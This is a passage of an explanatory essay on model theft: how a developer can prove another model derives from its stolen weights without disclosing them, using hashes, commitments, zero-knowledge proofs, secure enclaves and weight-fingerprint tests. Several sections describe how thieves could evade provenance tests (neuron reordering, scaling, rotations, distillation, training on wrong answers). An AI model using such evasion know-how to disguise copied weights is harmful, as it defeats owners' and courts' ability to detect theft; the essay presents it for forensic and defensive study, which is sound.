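# Model theft and the trust paradox: proving that a model derives from stolen weights without disclosing them

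## Model weights, copying and zero-knowledge proofs: the background

Model theft is taking a trained AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, without the consent of the developer who trained it. The developer who alleges the theft (the owner) seems unable to prove it without revealing its weights, and the developer who denies it (the accused) seems unable to rebut the charge without revealing its training data. This conflict between proof and secrecy is called the trust paradox. The proposed solution uses cryptographic tools that can prove a fact about data without revealing the data.

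### Weights

A large language model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, and a very long list of numbers, called weights, on which those operations act. The weights are random at the start of training. A training program feeds text through the model, measures how badly the model predicts each next piece of text, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If w is one weight, g the slope of the error with respect to that weight, and η a small step size, one training step replaces w with w − ηg. The program repeats this step many times. Nobody chooses the final values by hand, and two runs that begin from different random numbers end in different weights even when the data are the same.

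Good weights are expensive to produce. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts estimates by the research group Epoch AI and puts the most expensive training run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. The full cost of development is higher, because the final training run follows a long search for methods that work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million of that on final training runs. At two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, final runs took about 12% and 23% of such spending. Anyone who steals the finished weights benefits from the whole search without paying for it.

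Copying model weights costs almost nothing. The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes its weights for download, and Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, reports 1.7 trillion weights totalling 893 gigabytes. That fits on a one-terabyte drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit connection in about two hours. According to RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, a thief then needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture. RAND estimated that the computing power costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and said the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. RAND also said the size of the files helps the defender, because large transfers are easier to notice and block.

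Model weights are protected mostly by secrecy. An ordinary weights file contains nothing that links it to its maker or stops it from running on someone else's machine, and the owner cannot recall a copy. Developers therefore keep the file on their own servers and let customers query the model. Weights are easier to protect this way than know-how is. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as discrete digital artefacts that a company can centralise, whereas research ideas are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

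Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2022) warn in *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* that a litigant who reveals a trade secret to an adversary risks further leaks and even the loss of the secret's legal protection. A non-disclosure agreement lets the injured party claim damages after a leak but does not prevent one. A developer who publishes its weights gives up trade-secret protection and can rely at most on the terms of a licence.

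### How one model can come from another

The simplest case is an exact copy, in which every number is the same, though the files may look different on disk. Unsloth, a company that distributes models in convenient formats, repacked DeepSeek's V4-Flash model into another file format and then checked all 1,328 of its tensors (the blocks of numbers that hold a model's weights) against the official release. Every tensor was identical, bit for bit.

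Fine-tuning is further training that starts from existing weights. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) counts it among the most common changes developers make to a released model. It can greatly affect a model's ability, so a model that outperforms another may still be derived from it. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, a news report, describes how a new round of fine-tuning, with no change in architecture, lifted V4-Flash past DeepSeek's larger V4-Pro on independent tests.

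Merging combines the weights of several models into one. The simplest method takes a weighted average of the corresponding weights in two models with the same architecture. Other methods add up "task vectors", the differences in weights between a fine-tuned model and the model it started from. *From Construction to Injection* (2025) merged models in the ratios 1:0.2 and 1:0.4, so one parent model contributed much more than the other. Because a merged model has at least two parents, it may not have a single owner.

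Two more operations make a model smaller. Pruning removes weights, or whole components, that contribute little to the output. Quantisation stores each weight at lower precision, much like rounding 0.4137 to 0.4. Willison's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) lists V4-Flash at 284 billion weights and 160 gigabytes, or about 4.5 bits per weight. 42ailab's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* page describes a quantised build of 80.76 gigabytes, or about 2.3 bits per weight. Such coarse rounding changes most of the stored numbers, but the result is still usable as the same model.

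One model derives from another if someone produced its weights by starting from the other's. Fine-tuning, merging, pruning and quantisation all do this, and a thief can apply several of these operations in a row.

The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, defines distillation as training a second model (the "student") on the outputs of a first (the "teacher"). Inside one company, the student may also learn from the teacher's internal activations, the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer. An outsider who distils without permission often has only the answers, collected through ordinary queries. A student trained only on those answers may pick up much of the teacher's ability, but its weights did not start from the teacher's. This kind of distillation is therefore not derivation, and proving that it happened would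 not show that anyone stole the teacher's weights.

### Hashes, white-box tests and black-box tests

The obvious way to compare two files without exchanging them is to compare their hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. The widely used SHA-256 gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the hashes of two weights files match, the files are almost certainly identical.

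Matching hashes show that two files are exact copies, but a mismatch shows almost nothing about whether one model derives from the other. Designers of hash functions make sure that the smallest change in the input scrambles the whole output. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. If a thief runs a single training step on a stolen model, a weight might move from 0.41370 to 0.41369. The model would answer as it did before, but its hash would bear no resemblance to the old one, and the distance between the two hashes would give no hint of how close the weights are. The hash can also change without any training. 42ailab declined to split its large files into pieces for hosting because splitting would break their byte-for-byte identity with the original, and Unsloth's repacked file would fail a hash comparison although its numbers are the same.

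Identifying a derived model that isn't an exact copy requires a measure of similarity. Researchers look for a fingerprint, a measurement that stays nearly the same in a model's descendants and differs in unrelated models. A watermark serves the same purpose, but the owner deliberately adds it to the model. *AttnDiff* (2026), which proposes one such fingerprint, sorts earlier methods by the access they require. White-box methods need access to the model's weights or internal activations, while black-box methods need only its answers to queries.

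A white-box comparison requires access to the internals of both models, so the other party, an expert or a court must see each side's most valuable file, the weights, or at least measurements taken from it. A black-box test needs only a customer account with the accused's service, but it gives the tester much less evidence, and the accused controls the service that returns the answers.

### Commitments

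A commitment is a short published value that fixes hidden data. Bamberger and colleagues compare it to a locked box. The committer writes the data on paper, locks it in the box, and hands over the box but keeps the key. The commitment is hiding, which means the recipient learns nothing about the contents until the committer hands over the key. It is also binding, which means the committer cannot change the contents afterwards.

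One common commitment scheme uses a hash function H. The committer picks a long random string r, joins it to the data m, and publishes c = H(r, m). To open the commitment later, the committer reveals r and m, and anyone can recompute c. Without the random string, anyone with a guess at the data could hash the guess and compare the result with c. If the accused published a plain hash of its weights, for instance, the owner could tell whether they were an exact copy of its own.

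A developer who publishes a commitment to its weights on a given day can show years later that it held exactly those weights on that day. The commitment does not reveal the weights or show that they belong to the model the developer sells, so an accused developer could commit to an innocent model and serve a stolen one without breaking any cryptography. Bamberger and colleagues distinguish the guarantee that a published value pins down one dataset from the guarantee that this dataset is the one relevant to the case. Mathematics can provide the first, but the second has to come from elsewhere, such as a third party's attestation, existing records, an audit or the threat of punishment for perjury.

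### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a procedure between a prover, who holds some hidden data, and a verifier, who wants to know whether a particular statement about the data is true. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. The procedure must have three properties:

- **Completeness.** If the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the verifier accepts.
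- **Soundness.** If the statement is false, the verifier rejects, even when the prover cheats. A small chance of error remains, and the verifier can make it as small as necessary.
- **Zero knowledge.** The verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true, even when the verifier cheats. More exactly, the verifier could have generated everything that it sees in the exchange, with the same probabilities, without ever meeting the prover.

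Bamberger and colleagues adapt an example in which a man boasts that he can count the needles on a pine tree at a glance. He looks at the tree once. Then, out of his sight, his companion pulls off a handful of needles and counts them. He looks again and must say how many she took. If his boast is true, he can subtract the second total from the first and be right every time. If he is bluffing, he has to guess. When the handful is equally likely to hold any number from 1 to 100, a bluffer has a one in a hundred chance of being right once and a one in a million chance of being right three times running. Repeated correct answers convince the companion, but she hears only numbers she already knew and still doesn't know how many needles are on the tree.

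Her account of the exchange would not convince anyone who was absent, because she could have invented all of it. Cryptographers can remove this limitation with a non-interactive proof, a single message that anyone can check at any time. In the version that Bamberger and colleagues describe, the prover and verifiers must first agree on a random string that they all trust.

Every proof of this kind has a public statement and a private witness. The statement is, in practice, a checking program together with the values it refers to, and the witness is the hidden data that make the program output "yes". For the statement "77 is the product of two prime numbers", the program tests whether two given numbers are prime and multiply to 77, and the witness is the pair 7 and 11. (If the number were hundreds of digits long, the verifier could not simply work out the witness alone.) For an AI model, the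 statement might be that the prover holds weights that match a published commitment and score above 0.9 on a specified similarity test. The weights are then the witness.

The usefulness of such a proof depends on how the statement is worded. A valid proof establishes that the hidden weights got the score, but the verifier has to judge separately whether the test makes that score good evidence of theft.

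In principle, a prover can give a zero-knowledge proof of any statement that a program can check. Bamberger and colleagues explain one general method with their locked boxes. The prover cuts the witness into small pieces and commits to each. The verifier then runs the checking program on the closed boxes, one elementary operation at a time, using a special kind of commitment that lets two boxes be combined into a third. At the end, the prover hands over a key that opens only the last box, which contains a 1 if the check succeeded and a 0 if it failed. General methods often need too much computation, and cryptographers get much better results from constructions tailored to a narrow class of statements. A model with a trillion weights needs trillions of operations or more to produce an answer of ordinary length, so the choice of what to prove depends partly on how much computation is feasible.

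A zero-knowledge proof also assumes one prover who knows the entire witness, which is a problem when comparing two secret models, because the owner knows one and the accused knows the other. For such cases, Bamberger and colleagues suggest secure multiparty computation, in which the parties jointly run an agreed function on their separate secrets and learn only the result. Their example is a court that wants to know whether two litigants' secret formulas are close enough to count as the same.

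### Trusted execution environments

Another approach uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that runs code on hidden data. The processor keeps the data encrypted in memory, so even the person who operates the machine should be unable to read them. It takes a hash of the program it has loaded, runs the program, and signs a report of what it ran, which can include the hash and the result. The signing key sits inside the chip, and the manufacturer vouches for the key with a certificate that anyone can check. RAND lists this approach, known generally as confidential computing, among its urgent recommendations for protecting weights while they are in use, but concedes that it is harder to put in place than the others on its list.

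Anyone who relies on a signed report of this kind must trust the manufacturer, and trust that nobody has opened up the chip or found a flaw that leaks the key. Researchers have extracted such keys from commercial processors more than once, and anyone who has a key can sign reports of runs that never took place. With a zero-knowledge proof, the prover can use any machine, even one it has tampered with, because soundness rests on mathematical assumptions such as the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash. Zero-knowledge proofs are slower, though, because the prover typically has to do many times the work of the computation it is proving, while a protected processor runs a program at close to its normal speed.

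## The trust paradox stated as an argument

The term "trust paradox" comes from Anthony Coslett, who runs the company Fall Risk AI and used it in *Provenance Generalization and Verification Scaling for Neural Network Forensics* (2026). Coslett argues that the victim of a theft cannot prove that someone took its weights without disclosing them, and that a suspect cannot prove its innocence without disclosing its training data. The paper also proposes a remedy, a three-tier system that relies partly on zero-knowledge proofs. Coslett has a commercial interest in this remedy. The public record of *Agent Identity Is Not Model Identity*, a technical note in the same series, lists four pending patent applications, and Coslett discloses in the paper on the paradox that one of them covers the zero-knowledge system. Someone who sells a remedy gains if the dilemma looks harder to escape than it is,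 so each step of the argument deserves a separate check.

### The owner's side

The owner's half of the paradox rests on four premises:

1. Derivation is a relation between two models, so evidence of it must draw on both.
2. Answers to queries are not enough. The decisive evidence lies in the weights.
3. Anyone the owner wants to convince must inspect what the evidence rests on.
4. Inspection endangers the secret.

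If all four hold, the owner can convince someone only by putting its weights at risk. This is slightly weaker than Coslett's "cannot", because the owner may be able to prove the theft, but only by risking more than it could win.

A test for derivation needs evidence from both the original model and the suspect model, but the evidence doesn't have to be of the same kind. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (2026) proposes a black-box test in which the owner has full access to its own weights, collects published models as a reference, and needs only to query the suspect model. The owner can run this test without showing its weights to anyone.

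The premise itself is open to objection because some evidence does not involve comparing the models. An access log might show an employee copying the file, or a former colleague might testify to it. Cisco's standard of evidence for the origin of models accepts documentation in which the releasing organisation names the parent model and the method of derivation. It also accepts direct checks of the weights files and authoritative analysis by a third party, but not similar architectures or names. A thief is unlikely to publish such documentation, so the owner would need a leak, a witness or a court order to get it.

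Coslett bases the claim that answers are not enough on distillation experiments. *The Geometry of Model Theft* (2026) measured 72 experimental checkpoints (saved states of models) in two ways, from the weights and from the probabilities that a query service reports for possible next words. Under all 18 distillation procedures, the student's weights-based measurement stayed the same, within a set tolerance, while its query-based measurement moved up to 52% of the way towards the teacher's. Further training on fresh data then erased this trace of the teacher better than any deliberate attempt to hide it, but somewhat reduced the student's general ability. Coslett therefore treats query evidence as a warning that weakens with time, and the weights as lasting proof.

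Given these results, an owner who finds a resemblance in the answers could mistake distillation for theft of the weights. The resemblance can also fade. *The Deformation Laws of Neural Identity* (2026), a later paper in Coslett's series, concludes that a claim about a model's identity must specify which kind of measurement it concerns, because training affects each kind differently.

However, the trace that faded in the distillation experiments was one that the teacher's answers had left in a student. A model built directly on stolen weights may keep much more of the original's behaviour. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolic and colleagues (2025) used only queries to look for derived models among more than 600. They found 80–90% of the derived models, and 5–10% of the models they flagged were not derived. The models had at most 4 billion weights. If such a test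 works at least as well on large commercial models, the owner may not need to show any weights.

The premise about inspection reflects common practice in research on ownership tests. *Membership is Ownership* (2026) proposes a test for diffusion models, which are used mostly to generate images. In this test, a judge or court gets full access to the weights of both models, and the owner also relies on private evidence that the thief must not see. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026), a trusted authority may receive the owner's model, a set of test inputs, and the weights from which the owner began training.

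One reply is that people accept many claims without inspecting the evidence, as when they rely on an expert's report, so inspection by one trusted person might be enough for everyone else. Zero-knowledge proofs challenge the premise more directly. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes ZKROWNN, a system that lets an owner prove that a model contains their watermark without revealing the model or the secret input that triggers the watermark.

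Inspection puts at risk both the weights and the owner's test for recognising them. An inspector who keeps a copy of the weights can run, sell or publish the model, and one who learns how the test works can help the next thief avoid detection. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives* warns that anyone who knows a watermark's secret trigger can remove or forge the watermark. Bamberger and colleagues describe a similar problem for companies that plant fake entries in their databases to catch copyists. Once a company reveals which entries are fake, they become less useful for catching the next copyist.

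One objection to this argument is that the owner could let an expert inspect the weights on a machine that makes copying very hard. Another, specific to theft, is that a guilty accused already has the owner's weights, or a version of them, so showing them to the accused gives away little. The owner loses most when it shows its weights to an innocent rival or to third parties. An owner certain of its case would therefore have less to fear than the paradox suggests, as long as few people saw the weights. But to be that certain, it would usually need to compare the two models, which it has not yet been able to do.

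### The accused's side

Suppose the owner makes its accusation in public and the accused is innocent. To clear itself, the accused has to show that its weights came from its own training run and not from the owner's file. The evidence is the training data and the records of the run, such as code, logs and intermediate versions of the weights. This evidence is also secret, because it would reveal how the accused builds its models, and the data may include personal information or text that the accused has no right to share.

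Coslett's statement mentions only the training data, but the data alone would not clear anyone. A thief who fine-tunes stolen weights also has training data, and could present that data as what the whole model was trained on. Only the honest developer can account for the beginning of the run. *Attesting Model Lineage* assumes that a thief has the finished weights but not the original data or training settings, and so cannot perfectly reproduce the model's history. In that scheme the history helps the owner, but an accused developer who really trained its own model could offer the same kind of evidence in its defence.

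An accused developer may not have to prove anything. *Attesting Model Lineage* places the burden on the owner, on the principle "he who asserts must prove", and in court the developer can often wait for the owner to make its case. But customers, investors and journalists do not follow this rule, and a developer can lose business over an unproven accusation.

The accused might also submit its weights for comparison and keep its training data private. If a reliable white-box test found no resemblance, the charge would fail. The accused would still have to disclose a secret, but not the one Coslett names.

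### Where the two sides differ

Controls on copying can protect the owner's weights better than they protect the methods described in the accused's training records. Bamberger and colleagues point out that people cannot unlearn confidential information, even when they act in good faith. An expert who reads how a rival selected its data will remember the method. But nobody can memorise hundreds of billions of weights, so an inspector who leaves without a copy of them takes away very little.

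The owner also has the easier kind of claim to prove, that a link between the two models exists. A single resemblance would be enough if unrelated models almost never showed it. The accused claims that there is no link, and a test that finds nothing does not establish this, because a thief may have altered the model enough to defeat that test. The accused can instead rule out a link by proving the complete history of its model, from the random starting numbers to the finished weights. That history must have no gaps, because a thief could have inserted stolen weights at any missing stage.

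Even proof that one model derives from another does not establish theft. The accused may have had a licence, or may have obtained the weights from someone else without knowing where they came from. The owner needs other evidence to show how the weights left its servers.

On the other hand, the accused controls more of the evidence, since it holds the suspect model and all the records of how it was made, while the owner holds only its own weights. If the suspect model is secret, the owner could publish everything it has and still be unable to make a white-box comparison. Coslett's statement is about what the owner has to disclose, but that may not be enough.

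### Arrow's paradox and verification dilemmas

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described a similar conflict, which he called a "fundamental paradox" in the demand for information. A buyer cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it for nothing. A developer whose weights were stolen has the same difficulty as the seller of a secret, since he must disclose the weights to prove that another model derives from them, just as the seller must disclose the secret to prove its value.

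But Arrow's buyer wants the information itself, while a court needs to know only whether the suspect model derives from the owner's weights. A method that answered this question without disclosing the weights would be enough for the court. The same kind of method would help Arrow's buyer decide whether to pay, but he would still have to receive the information eventually.

Arrow added that the problem would disappear if the seller could keep property rights in the use of the information, because the buyer could then look first and still have to pay. For model weights this solution is circular. To enforce those rights, a developer must show that the other party's model came from its own, and the trust paradox makes this hard to show. Arrow thought that legal rights could be only a partial barrier, partly because it is hard to define an item of information sharply and tell it apart from similar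 ones.

Bamberger and colleagues, writing about law, call the broader problem a "verification dilemma". Someone who needs to prove a fact must either disclose more than the fact or give up the benefit of proving it. One of their examples is TargetSmart, a data company that worked for Democratic political campaigns. According to its legal complaint, TargetSmart showed source code and client information to an investment firm that had expressed interest in a deal. The firm turned out to represent TargetSmart's chief competitor and allegedly leaked the information to that competitor, despite a non-disclosure agreement.

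Bamberger and colleagues describe both halves of the trust paradox in litigation. A plaintiff who would have to reveal too much may decide not to sue, which leaves some wrongs without a remedy, and a defendant in the same position may settle a meritless claim. Their example of the defendant's problem is a dispute in which bottlers sued Coca-Cola over the price of syrup and a judge ordered the company to reveal secret ingredients under a protective order. Coca-Cola reportedly settled instead of complying, although Bamberger and colleagues could not confirm this. If it did settle, that does not show it had broken its contract. An accused AI developer that settles may likewise be protecting its training records rather than hiding a theft.

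Secrecy creates a verification dilemma only when there is a good reason for it. New York City's medical examiner refused to let defence lawyers see the source code of a program that analysed crime-scene DNA. In 2016 a federal judge found no legitimate proprietary reason for the refusal and ordered the office to reveal the code. A defence expert then found an undisclosed function that discarded data in certain circumstances. Bamberger and colleagues conclude that this was never a true verification dilemma, because nobody had a good reason to keep the code secret. By the same standard, an accused developer does not face a verification dilemma if it withholds its records only because they would prove its guilt.

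The conflict also arises when no one alleges that a model was stolen. *Show Me You Comply… Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes the conflict in audits of AI systems, where laws such as the EU's AI Act require verification but openness would expose confidential data and proprietary models. A bank that suspects a developer of training a model on its stolen customer records faces the same problem because it might have to disclose the records to prove its claim.

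### Four test cases

How much of the paradox remains depends on who can see which model. If both developers have published their weights, anyone can download and compare them, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the comparison. The owner has no secret weights to protect, so its half of the paradox disappears. The parties may still disagree about how much resemblance proves derivation, or whether the owner's licence allowed the use. The accused may still want to keep its training data secret, but it needs that data as evidence only if the comparison is inconclusive.

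Suppose that only the suspect model is public. The owner can download it and check its suspicion privately with a full white-box comparison. But if the premise about inspection holds, the owner still cannot convince anyone else without showing its own weights. Outsiders have good reason not to rely on the owner's word, because a dishonest accuser could download the suspect model, train it a little further and present the result as the stolen original. They therefore need evidence that the two models are related and that the accuser's weights existed first.

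An innocent accused party that has already published its weights also cannot show that they differ from the owner's, because it has never seen the owner's weights. It can challenge the owner to produce them or rely on its own training records. Both halves of the paradox therefore remain, even though one of the models is public.

Bamberger and colleagues describe a cryptographic procedure that fits this arrangement, using the example of a dispute over customer lists. The defendant reveals its list, the plaintiff publishes a commitment to its own, and the plaintiff then proves in zero knowledge how many entries the lists share. In the opposite arrangement, the plaintiff reveals its list and the defendant gives the proof. That version would suit an owner who had published its weights and suspected that a secret model derived from them. Bamberger and colleagues leave the choice to the court and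 the parties because each version requires a different side to disclose its list.

The paradox is strongest when both models are secret. The owner can only query the suspect model and may not be sure that a theft took place. Neither developer wants to be the first to hand over its weights for a white-box comparison. If the owner discloses first and the accused is innocent, the owner has given its weights to a rival that did not have them. If the accused had to disclose first, any competitor could obtain another company's weights by making an accusation. A guilty developer would refuse, but an innocent one also has reasons to, so refusal is weak evidence of guilt. In Bamberger and colleagues' version for two secret lists, the parties compute the result jointly, so both must cooperate.

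Finally, suppose both developers trust the same judge. Each gives its weights to the judge, who compares them and announces only the result. Bamberger and colleagues explain secure multiparty computation by imagining a trusted party who does the same and then disappears. Inspection then no longer endangers the secret, so there is no paradox between the two developers.

Real judges and experts still know what they learned after a dispute ends. When Calendar Research accused the ticket company StubHub of taking its secret source code, the parties disclosed confidential information to a neutral settlement expert. After they failed to settle, StubHub tried to hire the expert as its own witness, and the court disqualified the expert. As with a commitment, someone must also check that the files the judge receives belong to the model on sale. *Agent Identity Is Not Model Identity* points out that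 the usual security checks on AI systems authenticate software and credentials but do not verify which network is computing the answers.

The two developers may also be the only ones who trust the judge. A foreign regulator or sceptical customer who does not trust the judge learns only the verdict, and would have to see the weights to check it.

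## What counts as derivation, and how weights are compared

The owner's side of the trust paradox assumes that derivation is a relation between two models, so evidence of it must draw on both. Current white-box tests only partly support this, because they all need the suspect model's weights, but one can recognise a stolen model mainly from some of the owner's secret training images.

### The definition and its hard cases

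A model derives from another if it started from that model's weights, either directly or through several steps. If B is a fine-tuned copy of A, and C is a pruned copy of B, then C derives from A. Resemblance is evidence of derivation but not part of the definition. A thief can alter a copy until no known test connects it to the original, but the copy still derives from it.

A thief who copies a model and reorders its neurons therefore has a derived model, even though almost every number in the file has moved. A model is also still derived after heavy fine-tuning. Llemma, a mathematics model, derives from Meta's Llama 2 even though its developers trained it on another 750 billion tokens, which Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, put at 37.5% of Llama 2's own training budget. Llama 3.2-3B derives from the larger Llama 3.1-8B, which Meta pruned to make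 it. An enlarged model is derived too. *FNF* (2026) gives the example of SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers took the weights of Mistral-7B and expanded the model from 32 layers to 48.

A merge of three models derives from all three, but this is hard to prove when the three are fine-tuned versions of one public model. The merged model will strongly resemble each of them, mostly because of the ancestor they share, and it will also resemble a fourth version that was left out of the merge. An owner would have to show a resemblance beyond what the public ancestor explains. The tests by Zhu and colleagues cannot do this because they do not distinguish a model's parent from its sibling.

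Two models can have the same architecture and the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) without one being derived from the other. OpenLLaMA matches Llama 2 in both respects, but its developers trained it from scratch. Cisco's published standard, the Model Provenance Constitution, lists this case among eight exclusions. It also excludes models of different sizes in one family, such as Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, and separate runs that begin from the same random numbers. Zhu and colleagues instead call two models independent if their random starting weights were independent, so a test built on their definition could flag two runs that shared a starting point, even though neither used the other's trained weights.

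Zhu and colleagues, too, count a distilled model that began from fresh random weights as independent of its teacher. Cisco disagrees and treats distillation as indirect descent. However, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) explain in *Models don't have passports* that Cisco's standard counts only formal distillation as a link, not training on another model's synthetic text. This distinction is hard to apply, because an outsider who distils a model through its query service may be training on exactly such text. The narrower definition used by Zhu and colleagues also has a drawback, because a thief could distil a stolen model in private and delete the copy, and the new model would not count as derived from the stolen weights.

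Cisco labels a pair of models independent when the evidence is ambiguous. It reasons that a false positive leads immediately to an accusation, whereas later reviews and audits may still catch a false negative.

### Why a number-by-number comparison fails

Take a network with one input x, one output y and two hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies x by an input weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies what is left by an output weight. The network adds the two results. Suppose one neuron has input weight 1 and output weight 2, and the other has input weight −6 and output weight 3:

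y = 2·max(0, x) + 3·max(0, −6x)

For x = 1 the output is 2, and for x = −1 it is 18. Swapping the two neurons, with each keeping its own pair of weights, leaves every output the same, because the sum has the same two terms in a different order. But a file that lists the input weights and then the output weights changes from (1, −6, 2, 3) to (−6, 1, 3, 2), with no number in its old place.

Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how alike two lists of numbers are. It multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds the products, and divides the sum by the product of the lists' Euclidean lengths. Identical lists score 1, and unrelated lists usually score close to 0. Here the products are −6, −6, 6 and 6, which add up to 0, so a perfect copy scores the same as an unrelated network.

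A thief can make many such changes. Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 hidden neurons in each of its 32 blocks, and a thief can put the neurons within a block in any order. In networks like the one above, a thief can also multiply a neuron's input weight by ten and divide its output weight by ten. Attention layers, which relate the tokens of a text to one another, also allow rotations. The model computes two lists of numbers for each token, a query and a key, and combines queries with keys only by multiplying matching entries and adding the products. In the simplest form of attention, rotating all queries and keys together changes the weights but not these sums, just as turning two arrows together doesn't change the angle between them.

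One approach is to compare quantities that these changes cannot affect. *SELF* (2025) builds a fingerprint from the singular values and eigenvalues of attention weights, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) also uses such quantities and tests them on attention weights after random rotation and scaling. HuRef, a fingerprint based on a similar principle, compares products of weight matrices, but Zhu and colleagues found other transformations that evade it. They instead match up the neurons of the two models before comparing them.

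### Why a similarity score needs a baseline

A similarity score means little without scores for unrelated models to compare it with. For example, normalisation layers keep the values inside a model in a workable range. If their weights are positive and of similar size, they will have a high cosine similarity even when the models are unrelated. The lists (1.0, 1.2, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.8, 1.0) score 0.97, although one rises where the other falls. The dispute over Solar Open, a Korean language model, began with a high cosine similarity between normalisation weights.

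Raw distances can mislead in the other direction. Earlier researchers had found that some related models lie further apart than some unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues solved this by constructing a baseline for each pair, without training any new models:

1. Compute the similarity between models A and B.
2. Reorder A's neurons at random to make many copies that behave exactly like A. If A's random starting weights had come in that order, ordinary training would have produced the copy instead.
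3. Compute the similarity between each copy and B.
4. See where the real A ranks. If A and B are unrelated, every rank is equally likely.

If the real A scores higher than each of 99 copies, the p-value, which is the probability of that happening by chance, is 1 in 100. Zhu and colleagues also devised a faster version that can reach far smaller p-values, and tested their methods on 21 models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. The faster version gave all 69 related pairs, including Llama 2 and Llemma, p-values that were practically zero. It also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, to Llama 2.

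The guarantee behind these p-values does not depend on how B was made, so a strange training method cannot mislead an accuser into a false match. But a thief can escape detection by reordering the neurons after fine-tuning. To handle that case, Zhu and colleagues rely on the structure of Llama-type models, where each hidden neuron has two sets of input weights, called "gate" and "up", whose results the model multiplies together. Anyone who moves a neuron has to move both sets. The examiner feeds the same text to both models and pairs up their neurons twice, first by the gate values and then by the up values. The two pairings agree if the models are related, and otherwise agree only by chance.

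This version has no exact guarantee, but it held up well in experiments. Zhu and colleagues took a Llama 2 descendant and replaced each of its 32 feed-forward layers (the layers that contain these neurons), one at a time, with a new layer twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate the old one. The test still detected the relation, even in the replaced layer. To check for false accusations, they trained two 7-billion-weight models on the same data with different random starts and data orders. At four points in training, the test gave values between 0.027 and 0.81. The lowest is under the 5% threshold common in science and would wrongly mark the models as related, so a theft case needs a much stricter threshold. Such a threshold could still detect related models, whose values in the main experiment were below 10⁻³⁰⁰.

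Chang and colleagues searched a catalogue of 184 models for the 15 whose weights were most similar to those of each NVIDIA Nemotron model. Among Nemotron models that NVIDIA had built on Alibaba's Qwen weights, 20.9% of these neighbours were Qwen models, compared with a baseline of 12.0%, the Qwen share of the catalogue. For Nemotron models built on Llama weights, the share of Qwen neighbours was zero. Chang and colleagues treat this pattern as a signal for detection, not as proof of derivation, because shared training data or methods can also produce similarity.

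### Reconstructing the fine-tuning step

*Attesting Model Lineage*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, looks for traces of fine-tuning itself. The examiner needs the weights of the supposed parent (θP), the weights of the supposed child (θC), and the weights from which the parent's own training began (θ0). From these the examiner builds an artificial model:

θΔ = θ0 + θP − θC

The method assumes that the parent's knowledge equals what the child kept plus what fine-tuning changed, and it uses the artificial model to represent the change. For language models, the examiner gives all three models 300 prompts and collects five answers per prompt from each. A small trained network condenses each model's answers into a list of numbers, and another combines the child's list with the artificial model's. If the combined list is close enough to the parent's, the examiner declares the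 child and parent related.

The researchers tested the method on public descendants of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. It found 97% and 99% of the true relations, respectively, with false-positive rates of 2% and 1%. On 20 more models from four other families, it found 98–99%, with false-positive rates of 1–3%. Those are good rates for screening a model library, but a court would want more evidence before finding that a developer had stolen a model.

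The Llama experiments also did not test whether a thief's fine-tuned copy could be traced to a model trained from scratch. Meta has not released Llama's random starting weights, so the researchers used the finished Llama-3.1-8B as θ0, fine-tuned versions of it as parents, and further fine-tuned versions of those as children.

However, the method can estimate how distant a relation is. In a family of image classifiers, parents typically scored between 0.83 and 0.88, grandparents between 0.54 and 0.57, great-grandparents between 0.39 and 0.45, and unrelated models below about 0.2. This helps against an accuser who falsely presents a more distant relative as the parent.

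The researchers tried four ways to evade the test: distillation, random noise, heavier pruning, and training on wrong answers to the test inputs. Noise had little effect. Heavy pruning hid the origin of language models better than that of classifiers, but removing half the weights also seriously damaged the models. Training on wrong answers misled the test on language models, and the researchers' remedy is to use prompts that the thief has not seen.

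To see whether the test still works after distillation, researchers fine-tuned a stolen classifier and distilled it into a much smaller student network. The examiner then distilled the student back into the original architecture before running the test. Detection fell to 76% for the best student and 36% for the worst. A positive result would not prove that anyone took the weights, because a student trained on answers bought from the original model might also test positive.

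None of the four attacks reorders neurons. The formula subtracts weights position by position, so reordering would spoil the artificial model unless the examiner first put the neurons back in order.

### Testing for the owner's secret training images

*Membership is Ownership* describes a test for diffusion models that relies on memorisation. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it does this slightly better for images it trained on. The owner trains its model as usual but keeps part of the training set secret to use later as evidence.

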